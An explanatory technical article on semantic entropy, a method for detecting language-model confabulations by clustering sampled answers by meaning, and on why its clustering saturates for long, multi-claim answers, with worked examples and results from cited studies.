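# Why grouping whole answers by meaning fails for long, multi-claim outputs of language models

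## Semantic entropy and how it groups sampled answers

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a large language model is about the answer to a question. A program draws several answers to the question from the model, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. The score is low when the answers mostly agree and high when they scatter, and scattered answers are wrong more often. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, revised the formula and tried the method on newer models. The method needs no labelled examples or retraining, and one version needs only the text of the answers.

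Semantic entropy was developed on short answers, and its grouping step fails on a paragraph that states many facts.

A *claim* is a single factual statement that can be true or false by itself. "Paris is the capital of France" is one claim, while "Paris, the capital of France, lies on the Seine" contains two. Researchers disagree on how finely to divide a text into claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines a claim as an indivisible fact that a reader can check without the surrounding text.

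Semantic entropy targets errors called *confabulations*. Farquhar and colleagues use the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even under identical instructions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead apply the term to nearly the opposite case, an error that persists under every rephrasing and every sampling setting they try.

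### Wording and meaning

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different runs. Comparing several answers shows how much they vary, which a single answer cannot show. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact well, but they are likely to differ if it is making something up.

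The usual measure of such spread is entropy. For outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally probable. Since a model supplies a probability for every word sequence it generates, one could compute the entropy over word sequences. The Oxford research group OATML explains in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the blog post that accompanied the *Nature* paper, that this works badly because the calculation does not distinguish between different wordings of the same answer and answers with different meanings.

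Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, and the model is unsure which city is right. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" with the same probability, the entropy over word sequences is still 0.94, because the two ways of naming Paris count as different outcomes. Grouping them into one outcome with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33, which fits a model that is fairly sure of its answer.

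### Sorting answers into clusters

The method therefore needs a test for whether two answers mean the same thing, and it uses one from linguistics called *bidirectional entailment*. Text A *entails* text B if B must be true whenever A is. The method treats two texts as having the same meaning when each entails the other. It checks this with a *natural language inference* (NLI) model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

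The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Sample M answers to the question from one model, changing only the random seed.
2. Put the first answer into a cluster, that is, a group of answers with one meaning.
3. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster. If each entails the other, given the question, add the answer to that cluster.
4. If the answer matches no existing cluster, open a new cluster for it.
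5. When every answer has a place, compute the entropy over the clusters.

Entailment has to be judged given the question. The word "Paris" states nothing by itself, so it entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to the question. Kuhn and colleagues therefore attached the question to both answers before giving the pair to DeBERTa-large, an NLI model with 1.5 billion parameters. For the sentence-length answers in the later paper, Farquhar and colleagues instead put the question and both answers into a prompt and asked GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, whether one entailed the other. They chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

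Comparing a new answer with only one member of each cluster saves a good deal of work. Any member can stand for its cluster because if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Ten answers require at most 45 pairs of comparisons, and far fewer when most answers fall into one or two clusters. However, NLI models make mistakes and sometimes classify two texts as equivalent when they are only close in meaning. The inference from A to C can then fail, and the clusters can depend on the order in which the program takes the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this defect and report that it caused no noticeable trouble on their data.

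The sorting is accurate on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand for each of two question sets, and the NLI model's judgements matched their labels about 93% of the time on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and about 95% on CoQA (conversational questions about a given passage). The sorting is less accurate when answers are nonsensical. At a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, many CoQA answers were jumbled words from the passage, and agreement fell to 61% in a hand check of 100 judgements. Some mistakes come from the subject matter. OATML describes a case in which the system put "brain" and "central nervous system" into one cluster, although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

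### From clusters to a score

There are two ways to decide how much probability each cluster holds. The likelihood-weighted version uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own answers. For a question x and a cluster C<sub>i</sub>, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in the cluster and divides by the total for all M sampled answers:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(s_j \mid x)}$$

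Semantic entropy is then the entropy of these cluster probabilities:

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

An answer's raw probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every added token, and a longer answer would get less weight than a shorter one with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which they say has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. They also changed the estimator. The 2023 paper averaged the logarithms of the cluster probabilities with equal weights, whereas the formula above weights each logarithm by its cluster's probability. OATML reports much better results from this change.

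*Discrete semantic entropy* dispenses with the model's probabilities and takes a cluster's probability to be its share of the sampled answers:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{|C_i|}{M}$$

The entropy formula stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this version because GPT-4's output probabilities were not available when they ran their experiments. They found that it performs about as well as the weighted version.

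Take an invented case with the Sotorasib question and M = 10. Seven of the sampled answers name KRAS G12C in various wordings, two name KRAS G12D, and one names some other protein. The clusters have sizes 7, 2 and 1, and the discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

If the model had given the three clusters 80%, 15% and 5% of the total probability, the weighted score would be 0.61. If all ten answers had named the same target, both scores would be zero. Grouping by exact wording would instead give ten differently phrased answers the highest possible score, even if they all agreed. This maximum is ln M for M samples, or ln 10 = 2.30 for ten, and occurs when every answer is alone in its cluster. Long answers often reach this maximum.

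The score depends on the number of clusters as well as the size of the largest. Ten answers split evenly into two clusters score 0.69, slightly less than the 0.80 of the example, even though the largest cluster in the example has seven answers instead of five. The score therefore measures spread, and one cannot read the chance of an error directly from it.

Ten samples also underestimate the spread, because they tend to miss the rarer meanings. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) used the weighted score from 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value and found that the discrete score was lower, on average, at the sample sizes people use in practice. Under a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, they calculate that ten samples can be expected to miss at least one meaning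 when there are more than four. Correcting for the unseen meanings made their entropy estimate more accurate and somewhat improved the detection of wrong answers.

### Errors that the model repeats

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

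Kuhn and colleagues first tested semantic entropy by sampling ten answers per question from OPT, a family of open models. With the largest model they used, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It worked because the ten answers formed more clusters when the model was wrong. On TriviaQA, they formed 1.89 clusters on average for questions the model answered correctly and 3.89 for questions it answered wrongly. On CoQA, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. Even when the model was wrong, many of the ten answers still shared a meaning, so the score could move higher or lower.

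Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that comes out the same in every sample. If a model has learnt a common misconception and repeats it ten times, all ten answers form one cluster and the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a fact the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these errors from their definition of confabulation and state that the method does not address them. They also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and answers that a model has learnt to give because they mislead the user.

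Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the size of this blind spot on short answers to trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 further samples and used an NLI model to check whether all of them meant the same as the original. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that repeated, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. Values below 0.5 are to be expected because a repeated error has an entropy close to zero, while some right answers vary a little and so have a higher entropy than the wrong ones.

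Repeated errors are also common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all samples agree in meaning, they agree on a wrong answer nearly half the time. Larger models may not help. Tan and colleagues compared nine models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that vary between samples became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, semantic entropy will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow. Checking answers against a second model may help, since different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. But semantic entropy uses no evidence from outside the model being tested.

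### Results on single sentences

The main evidence for the method comes from the 2024 paper. Farquhar and colleagues gave six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and elementary mathematics. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the sets because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. They prompted the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters, with a standard deviation of 70. GPT-4 marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer.

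With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over word sequences. Asking the model for the probability that its own answer is true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state gave 0.687. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. These figures count every kind of mistake, including repeated errors that the method cannot detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on how well it finds confabulations. The six models date from 2023, and the exact numbers may not carry over to current ones.

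A sentence of about a hundred characters rarely contains more than one or two claims, so two such sentences can be grouped by whether they give the same answer to the question. Longer texts are harder to group this way because they may agree on some points and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that semantic entropy is "most natural for sentences that express a single proposition", and they scored the claims in paragraph-length biographies one by one.

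## Why long answers end up in clusters of one

Two paragraphs about the same person rarely mean exactly the same thing, even if one model wrote both and made no mistake in either. Bidirectional entailment therefore tends to put each sampled paragraph in its own one-member cluster, called a *singleton*. When all M sampled answers are in singletons, discrete semantic entropy reaches its maximum of ln M regardless of their content, which is called *saturation*. If every question in a test saturates, every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

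### How the chance of a match shrinks

Two texts entail each other only if they make the same claims, apart from any that follow from the rest. One disagreement among twenty claims is enough to separate them, and one extra true detail can be too. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), an NLI model gave low scores to pairs of correct short answers that differed mainly in how much detail they gave.

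Suppose any two answers cover the same k claims and agree on each claim with probability q, independently of the other claims. They agree on all k claims with probability q<sup>k</sup>. Ten sampled answers form 45 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is 45q<sup>k</sup>.

| Claims per answer (k) | Chance that two answers match, q = 0.9 | Matching pairs out of 45, q = 0.9 | Matching pairs out of 45, q = 0.99 |
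|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 40.5 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 26.6 | 42.8 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 15.7 | 40.7 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 5.5 | 36.8 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.23 | 27.2 |

A fairly consistent model can have an agreement rate of 0.9. If a claim has two possible versions and the model states one of them 95% of the time, two answers agree on it with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. At 20 claims, about 36% of such a model's answers give the usual version of every claim, so a cluster of three or four typically forms among ten samples. With four answers together and six alone, the entropy is 1.75, which is still below the maximum of 2.30. At 50 claims and q = 0.9, the entropy is usually at its maximum, because the expected number of matching pairs is only 0.23 and all ten answers are singletons at least 77% of the time.

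If paired answers agree on each claim 99% of the time, more than half of the pairs still match at 50 claims (last column), so length alone does not saturate the score.

Independence is the weakest premise. An answer that places someone's birth in Vienna will probably also call her Austrian, and two answers that agree on the first point will nearly always agree on the second. Without independence the chance of a full match is still a product,

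$$P(\text{match}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k,$$

but each factor q<sub>i</sub> is now the probability of agreeing on claim i given agreement on all the claims before it. Suppose that 50 claims fall into ten bundles of five, and that the claims in a bundle always agree or disagree together. Only ten factors are then below 1. The chance of a match is 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.35 instead of 0.005, and about 16 pairs match instead of 0.23.

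Correlation can even keep the chance of a match from falling to zero. For example, a model might recite a memorised text in most of its samples, so that half of all pairs of samples agree on every claim, while the other pairs agree on each claim with probability 0.8. The average agreement per claim is still 0.9, but the chance of a match never falls below one half, however long the answers become. It falls towards zero only if new claims keep adding opportunities to disagree.

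The calculation also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, tested six language models as judges on artificial sentences that listed a man's hobbies. When two sentences listed the same hobbies in a different order, the judges called them equivalent between 17% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. When the hobbies differed, the judges wrongly called the sentences equivalent between almost 0% and 77% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the two rates were 87% and 7%.

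Missed matches create more singletons, while false matches reduce their number. At a false-match rate of 7%, ten answers with ten different meanings would produce about three false matches among their 45 pairs. The score would then fall below its maximum because of these errors, regardless of the facts in the answers.

Some researchers loosen the test. *VISTA* (2026), which audits models that take both images and text, tells its judge to compare only the core claims of two answers and ignore differences in wording or level of detail. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, has GPT-5-mini sort all the answers at once by clinical meaning, with separate clusters for different diagnoses or drugs. Both rules put more answers in the same cluster. They work best when one claim clearly matters most, such as a recommended treatment. A biography has no such claim, and a judge that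 picks one will overlook a wrong date elsewhere in the text. *Calibrated?* calls the clustering of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined", because several groupings can be valid at different levels of abstraction.

### Full marks for uncertainty with no fact in doubt

So far the two answers have covered the same points and differed only in what they stated about each one. But a model writing a paragraph also selects which facts to mention, and this *content selection* varies from sample to sample.

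A model may have learned fifteen facts about a scientist, with no uncertainty about any of them. If it writes short biographies that each mention five of these facts, picked at random, there are 3,003 possible selections. Bidirectional entailment treats each selection as a separate meaning.

Compare two of these biographies. The first fact in one of them appears in the other with probability 5/15. If it does, the second fact appears there with probability 4/14, and so on:

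$$\frac{5}{15}\times\frac{4}{14}\times\frac{3}{13}\times\frac{2}{12}\times\frac{1}{11} = \frac{1}{3003}$$

The geometric mean of these five factors is 0.20, far below the 0.9 in the table, so five claims are enough to make a match very unlikely. The probability that ten samples are all different is about 0.985. In that case, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, although no fact is in doubt and no two biographies contradict each other. On average, two biographies share 1.67 of their five facts. Clustering discards this *partial overlap*, in which two answers share some claims but not all.

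A second model invents five new details for every biography. Its ten answers also form ten clusters of one, so its score is again 2.30. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that a yes-or-no test of equivalence divides the answers into classes, and semantic entropy depends only on how the answers are distributed over those classes. Here, ten compatible biographies have the same distribution as ten contradictory ones, so they get the same score.

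The fifteen-fact example uses the same model of text as Liu's hobby lists. Liu treats a text as an unordered set of elementary propositions, an idea from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. Each proposition states one atomic fact and is logically independent of the others. Two texts are equivalent if they contain the same set of propositions. In the example, there are 3,003 ways to select five facts and 120 ways to order each selection, which makes 360,360 possible texts before any change of wording. Clustering correctly merges the 120 orders of each selection and leaves the 3,003 selections in separate clusters. Liu used the model to generate test data with a known entropy and only two or three clusters, and lists partial agreement between texts as a limitation of the method.

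Real models pick prominent facts about a person more often than obscure ones. Suppose the model always mentions the three best-known facts and picks the other two from the remaining twelve. That leaves 66 possible selections, and ten samples are all different about 49% of the time. The score still hardly changes, because one matching pair among ten answers lowers it only from 2.30 to 2.16.

Farquhar and colleagues encountered the problem of content selection in biographies. When a model regenerated a sentence from the text before it, the new versions often covered different aspects of the person's life, for example family in one sample and profession in the next. Computing semantic entropy over these versions would have been simple, but in their view the differences reflected the model's uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than about the facts themselves.

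Their data also suggest that, in paragraphs of ordinary length, variation in which facts the model includes matters more than uncertainty about the facts. They extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies, or about seven each. If q = 0.9 and every answer covers the same seven claims, about 21 of the 45 pairs of answers would still match. At that length, all ten answers are likely to end up in separate clusters only if the model is much less consistent about the facts or varies which ones it mentions.

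### The ceiling and the mixture

The well-informed model's score of 2.30 is misleading for two reasons, only one of which involves the number of samples.

The model in the example has 3,003 equally likely meanings to express, so the true entropy is ln 3,003, or 8.0. An estimate from ten samples cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30, and one from a hundred cannot exceed ln 100, or 4.61. It takes about 65 samples to have an even chance that any two share a meaning. Liu proves that the estimated entropy approaches the true value as the number of texts grows, provided the number of clusters grows more slowly than the square root of the number of texts. During saturation this condition is not met, because every new text forms a new cluster.

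More samples would eventually remove this ceiling and separate the two models. If the inventing model also picks five topics out of fifteen and has ten equally likely versions of each detail, its true entropy is 8.0 + 5 ln 10 = 19.5, compared with 8.0 for the model that knows everything.

Unlimited samples would still leave a problem, because the true entropy adds two different things together. Let S be the selection of facts that an answer mentions and V what the answer states about them. An answer's meaning C consists of both, so the chain rule for entropy gives

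$$H(C) = H(S) + H(V \mid S).$$

The first term measures how much the choice of content varies. The second measures how much the stated facts vary once that choice is fixed, and only this term reflects doubt about facts. For the model that knows all fifteen facts, the first term is 8.0 and the second is zero.

Another model might always write about the same five topics but have four equally likely versions of each, at most one of them correct. The first term of its entropy is zero and the second is 5 ln 4, or 6.9. On average, at least three quarters of its claims are wrong, yet its true entropy is lower than that of the model that is always right, so with unlimited samples semantic entropy would rank the accurate model as more uncertain. With ten samples, both models would usually score 2.30.

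Content selection can also affect a one-line answer if the question allows several. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 such questions. One asks for a piece of classical music by Beethoven and has several hundred correct answers, so a model can answer it differently every time and never be wrong. When the researchers drew 100 answers to each question from GPT-4o-mini, the number of distinct answers correlated only weakly with the number of correct ones. The size of the first term is therefore hard to predict from the question.

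McCabe and colleagues caution that scores of this type are better read as signs of semantic diversity than of factual error. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses semantic entropy to measure such diversity. At each step of a task, it samples ten candidate solutions, clusters them by meaning and treats the entropy as a sign of conceptual variety, so a high score is desirable.

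### What the model's own probabilities add

The likelihood-weighted version gives answers unequal weights even when each forms its own cluster, so it might seem to avoid saturation. What it measures in that case depends on the formula.

Kuhn and colleagues originally estimated semantic entropy by averaging over the clusters:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

Here |C| is the number of clusters. When each cluster contains one answer, the cluster's probability is the probability of that answer's word sequence. The formula then averages −ln p over the sampled sequences, which is the usual sampling estimate of the entropy over word sequences. The clustering therefore has no effect, and differences in wording count as uncertainty again.

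The 2024 formula divides each probability by the total for all the samples, so only their relative sizes matter. Suppose that ten long answers each form their own cluster, and that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.75 in five of them and 0.65 in the other five. The weighted score is 2.300, compared with a maximum of 2.303. Averaging over hundreds of tokens tends to give long answers similar means, so the weights hardly affect the score.

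Without the correction for length, the entropy can instead fall close to zero, which would normally indicate near-certainty, even though all ten answers differ in meaning. This happens when one answer takes nearly all the weight. For example, two 300-token answers with average log-probabilities of −0.30 and −0.35 per token differ in total probability by a factor of e<sup>15</sup>, or more than three million.

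The weights also make little difference on short answers. McCabe and colleagues compared the cluster probabilities under the two versions for five models and four question sets. In every combination, switching versions moved an average of about 5% of the probability or less between clusters.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, report that on long one-sentence outputs the weighted score often reverts to entropy over word sequences and the discrete score becomes constant. They tested Phi-3-mini, a small open model, on one-sentence summaries and email subject lines. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves when one discards the most uncertain outputs first, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. They measured quality with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text. Semantic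 entropy reached 0.36 and entropy over word sequences 0.43. On translation the values were 0.70 and 0.73. Grouping by meaning made the results slightly worse on these tasks, although it had helped a lot on trivia questions.

However, the discrete score reached 0.37 on the summarisation tasks. A constant score could not rank the outputs, so saturation cannot have been complete there.

### Corrections for clusters that the sample missed

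If the trouble is that ten samples miss most of the possible meanings, a statistical correction for the missing ones might help. McCabe and colleagues borrow theirs from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible answers the sample has captured, uses the number of singletons, f<sub>1</sub>:

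$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{M}$$

In the Sotorasib example, the clusters contain 7, 2 and 1 answers, so there is one singleton and the coverage is 0.9. Dividing the three observed clusters by 0.9 gives an estimate of 3.3 possible meanings. If all ten answers are singletons, the coverage is zero and the estimate would require dividing by zero. A coverage of zero describes the sample fairly, but it doesn't show whether twenty or three thousand meanings are missing.

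McCabe and colleagues switch to another estimate when every answer is in its own cluster. This estimate treats the answers as points in a network, weights each link by the average of the two entailment probabilities, and infers the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network. It is a sum of one term per answer, none larger than 1, so for ten samples it cannot exceed ten, even though the fifteen-fact model has 3,003 possible meanings.

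The corrected entropy is higher than ln M. With ten singletons, it is between about 3.5 and 3.7 for any network estimate from 2 to 10, which is closer to the true value of 8.0 than ln 10, or 2.30. But it is nearly the same for every saturated question, so it is hardly any better for ranking them. The network estimate itself can still vary between saturated questions, because it uses degrees of entailment instead of yes-or-no matches.

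The correction works on the samples it was designed for, those in which some meanings recur. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error of the ten-sample estimate from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8, depending on the model. The error was measured against the entropy from 100 samples, which cannot exceed 4.61. McCabe and colleagues prompted for a single brief sentence and stopped each answer at 100 tokens. *SENECA* (2026), a later estimator for small samples, also prompts for a single brief sentence. Neither correction addresses content selection, because even a perfect estimate of H(C) would still contain H(S).

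Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, describe a method that cannot saturate. Their program represents each answer as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then groups the points. It considers only groupings with at least two clusters and fewer clusters than answers, because their measure of cluster quality has no meaning when every answer is in its own cluster. They apply the method to short factual answers. Given ten biographies that all differed in meaning, it would still put at least two in the same cluster, and with equal weights the highest possible score would be 2.16 instead of 2.30.

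### Cluster counts in practice

Nguyen and colleagues found that longer answers tended to form more clusters. They drew ten answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the answers and the number of clusters. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that longer answers always came with more clusters.

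The prompt asked for as brief a reply as possible, and the answers were very short. Over five question sets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words and Phi-3-mini 4.9, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama-2-7B. A four-word answer seldom contains more than one claim, so the lower chance that answers with many claims will agree cannot explain much of the correlation. Extra detail could explain part of it, since "Paris" and "Paris in northern France" may fail the entailment test.

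Question difficulty could also explain the correlation between length and number of clusters. A model that does not know the answer may write longer replies and also give a different reply each time, in which case length would not be causing the extra clusters. Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of clusters alone detected wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B with an average AUROC of 0.79, the same as semantic entropy, so the questions with many clusters tended to be the ones the model got wrong. This is compatible with difficulty as the cause, but the correlation cannot separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by asking the same questions several times, with instructions to answer in a word, a sentence or a paragraph, and counting the clusters at each length.

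There is little sign that longer answers hurt discrete semantic entropy at these lengths. Its average AUROC was 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers were nearly twice as long, and 0.80 for Phi-3-mini, whose answers were longer still. Its advantage over the entropy of word sequences disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B, where both scored 0.79, but length can't be the whole reason, because the advantage remained for Phi-3-mini (0.80 to 0.74). Nguyen and colleagues found that their own score, which is based on graded similarity, outperformed semantic entropy by the most on questions with many clusters.

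Nguyen and colleagues left answers of several sentences to future work. For paragraphs, the case for saturation rests on the arithmetic and on the changes of topic that Farquhar and colleagues describe. The 21 people in their biography set would allow a simple test. If a model varies its facts as freely as in the fifteen-fact example, ten biographies of one person should form nearly ten clusters. If it repeats the same seven facts each time, and each fact matches between two biographies 90% of the time, nearly half of the pairs of biographies should still match.

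## Partial overlap and extra detail between two answers

Two answers that make several claims can be related in more ways than the yes-or-no test of bidirectional entailment can distinguish. If we treat an answer as a set of claims, as Liu does, and assume that no claim follows from the others, four relations cover nearly every case.

### Four relations and one test

Two answers are *equal* if they make the same claims. One *contains* the other if it makes all of the other's claims and at least one more. Two answers *partly overlap* if they share some claims and each also makes a claim that the other lacks. They are *contradictory* if a claim in one and a claim in the other cannot both be true, however much else they share. Two answers can also share no claims, as in about 8% of the pairs in the fifteen-fact example. One can treat this as an overlap of zero.

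The *shared fraction* of two answers is the number of claims that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. The table compares the answer {a, b, c} with four others. The claim c* contradicts c, for example by giving a different year of birth.

| Second answer | Relation to {a, b, c} | Shared fraction | {a, b, c} entails it | It entails {a, b, c} | Same cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
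| {a, b, c} | equal | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| {a, b, c, d} | contains it | 3/4 | no | yes | no |
| {a, b, e} | partly overlaps | 1/2 | no | no | no |
| {a, b, c*} | contradictory | 1/2 | no | no | no |

Only answers with the same meaning pass the test. The clustering step treats the other three relations alike, although an extra true fact and a conflicting claim indicate very different things about a model's reliability.

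The clustering step discards some of the information in an NLI model's labels. A correct model labels containment "entailment" in one direction and "neutral" in the other, partial overlap "neutral" in both directions, and contradiction "contradiction" in both. The shared fraction also loses information, because it is 1/2 for both partial overlap and contradiction in the table. The claims in {a, b, c} and {a, b, e} may all be true, but at least one claim in {a, b, c} or {a, b, c*} must be false.

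### Harmless detail that splits clusters

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of their method failing when one answer contains another. They asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the digital service of BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched. The reference answer was 1998. Of the three sampled answers they print, one gives 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the answers formed two clusters and the method flagged a confabulation. Entropy over word sequences did not flag one. They describe the clustering as overly sensitive here, since the exact day probably does not matter to the question, but add that the same split would be right in other contexts.

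When three answers are split into a group of two and a group of one, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.64. This is not far below the 0.80 in the Sotorasib example, where three of the ten answers were wrong.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* reports low entailment scores for pairs of correct answers to 1,000 questions. For each question, the researchers sampled 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. A typical pair is "Charles Darwin" and a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The researchers averaged an NLI model's entailment probability over both directions, and the mean for the 1,000 pairs was 0.29.

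Extra detail cannot fully explain these low scores. If the longer answer contains the shorter one, a perfect judge would find entailment in only one direction, and the scores for the two directions would average 0.5, so the NLI model must often have missed that entailment. In another test in the same paper, the model's mean score was 0.27 for pairs of a full sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and a bare reference answer, such as "Paris", which differ in form but hardly in content. The mismatch between a fragment and a sentence may therefore lower scores as much as the added facts do.

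To address this, they further train an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can compute how similar two texts are. Each training example has three answers to one question, two correct and one wrong. Training raises the similarity between the correct answers and lowers their similarity to the wrong one. The encoder takes the question as input along with each answer. After training, the mean similarity for the 1,000 pairs of shortest and longest answers was 0.80.

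That number somewhat overstates how well the encoder works. The test pairs come from the same language model and the same collection of questions as the training triples, though from a different part of the collection. A similarity of 0.80 is also not on the same scale as an entailment probability of 0.29, and a high similarity means little unless answers with different meanings score low. The researchers checked this by having a language model replace the key fact in correct answers, for instance Darwin with Alfred Wallace. The mean similarity between the original and altered answers was 0.91 before training and 0.45 afterwards. Their program puts two answers in one cluster if their similarity is above 0.5, so a fair number of contradictory pairs are probably still grouped together. A stricter threshold of 0.7 gave better results.

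The best score built on the trained encoder had a mean AUROC of 0.76 over 18 combinations of model and question set, half of them with images. The strongest existing method had a mean of 0.68. Both use numerical similarities between all pairs of answers instead of clusters. Replacing the NLI model with the encoder raised the mean AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.72.

The gain was largest on TriviaQA, where the score for discrete semantic entropy rose from 0.58 to 0.84. Kuhn and colleagues had reached 0.83 there with an ordinary NLI model and short answers, while the newer experiment put no limit on the length or form of the answers. The two experiments also used different language models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that semantic entropy can lose most of its usefulness when answers merely become wordier, and that a better method of comparing answers can restore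 it.

None of these tests covers answers in which more than one claim matters. All six question sets have short reference answers, and a language model marks each answer only by whether it matches the reference, so additional facts don't affect the mark. The training triples follow the same rule. An answer that names Darwin but gives the wrong year counts as correct, so the training moves it towards the other correct answers. This rule suits a question about who wrote the book, but not a biography, where the year matters too.

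### Accepting entailment in one direction

One can also keep the NLI model but relax the rule that two answers must entail each other. Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, argue that entailment in both directions is unnecessary if two answers agree on what the question asks. In their example, the question is about the capital of France, and one answer is "Paris" while another names Paris and adds details about its romance and two thousand years of history. They score each pair of answers by the larger of the two entailment probabilities. A new answer's score for a cluster is the average of its pair scores with all the members.

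The new answer joins the best cluster unless its entailment score for that cluster is lower than α/(α + |C|), where |C| is the number of clusters so far and α is 0.5. This threshold falls from 0.33 with one cluster to 0.05 with nine, so a new answer needs weaker entailment to join a cluster when there are already many. The rule therefore works against saturation, but partly because of the number of clusters rather than what the answers mean.

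Kaur and colleagues tested two models on CoQA and TriviaQA. They measured the average accuracy of the remaining answers as they discarded more and more of the uncertain ones. With GPT-4 marking the answers, the new clustering raised this average from 84.6% to 85.2% on CoQA and from 84.7% to 85.3% on TriviaQA. The researchers changed several parts of the clustering at once, so one cannot tell how much of the small gain comes from accepting one-way entailment.

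Farquhar and colleagues use a more careful version in their work on biographies, where they compare single claims with short answers to questions about those claims. They count two texts as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. They relaxed the rule because DeBERTa, the NLI model they used for this step, misses somewhat more entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

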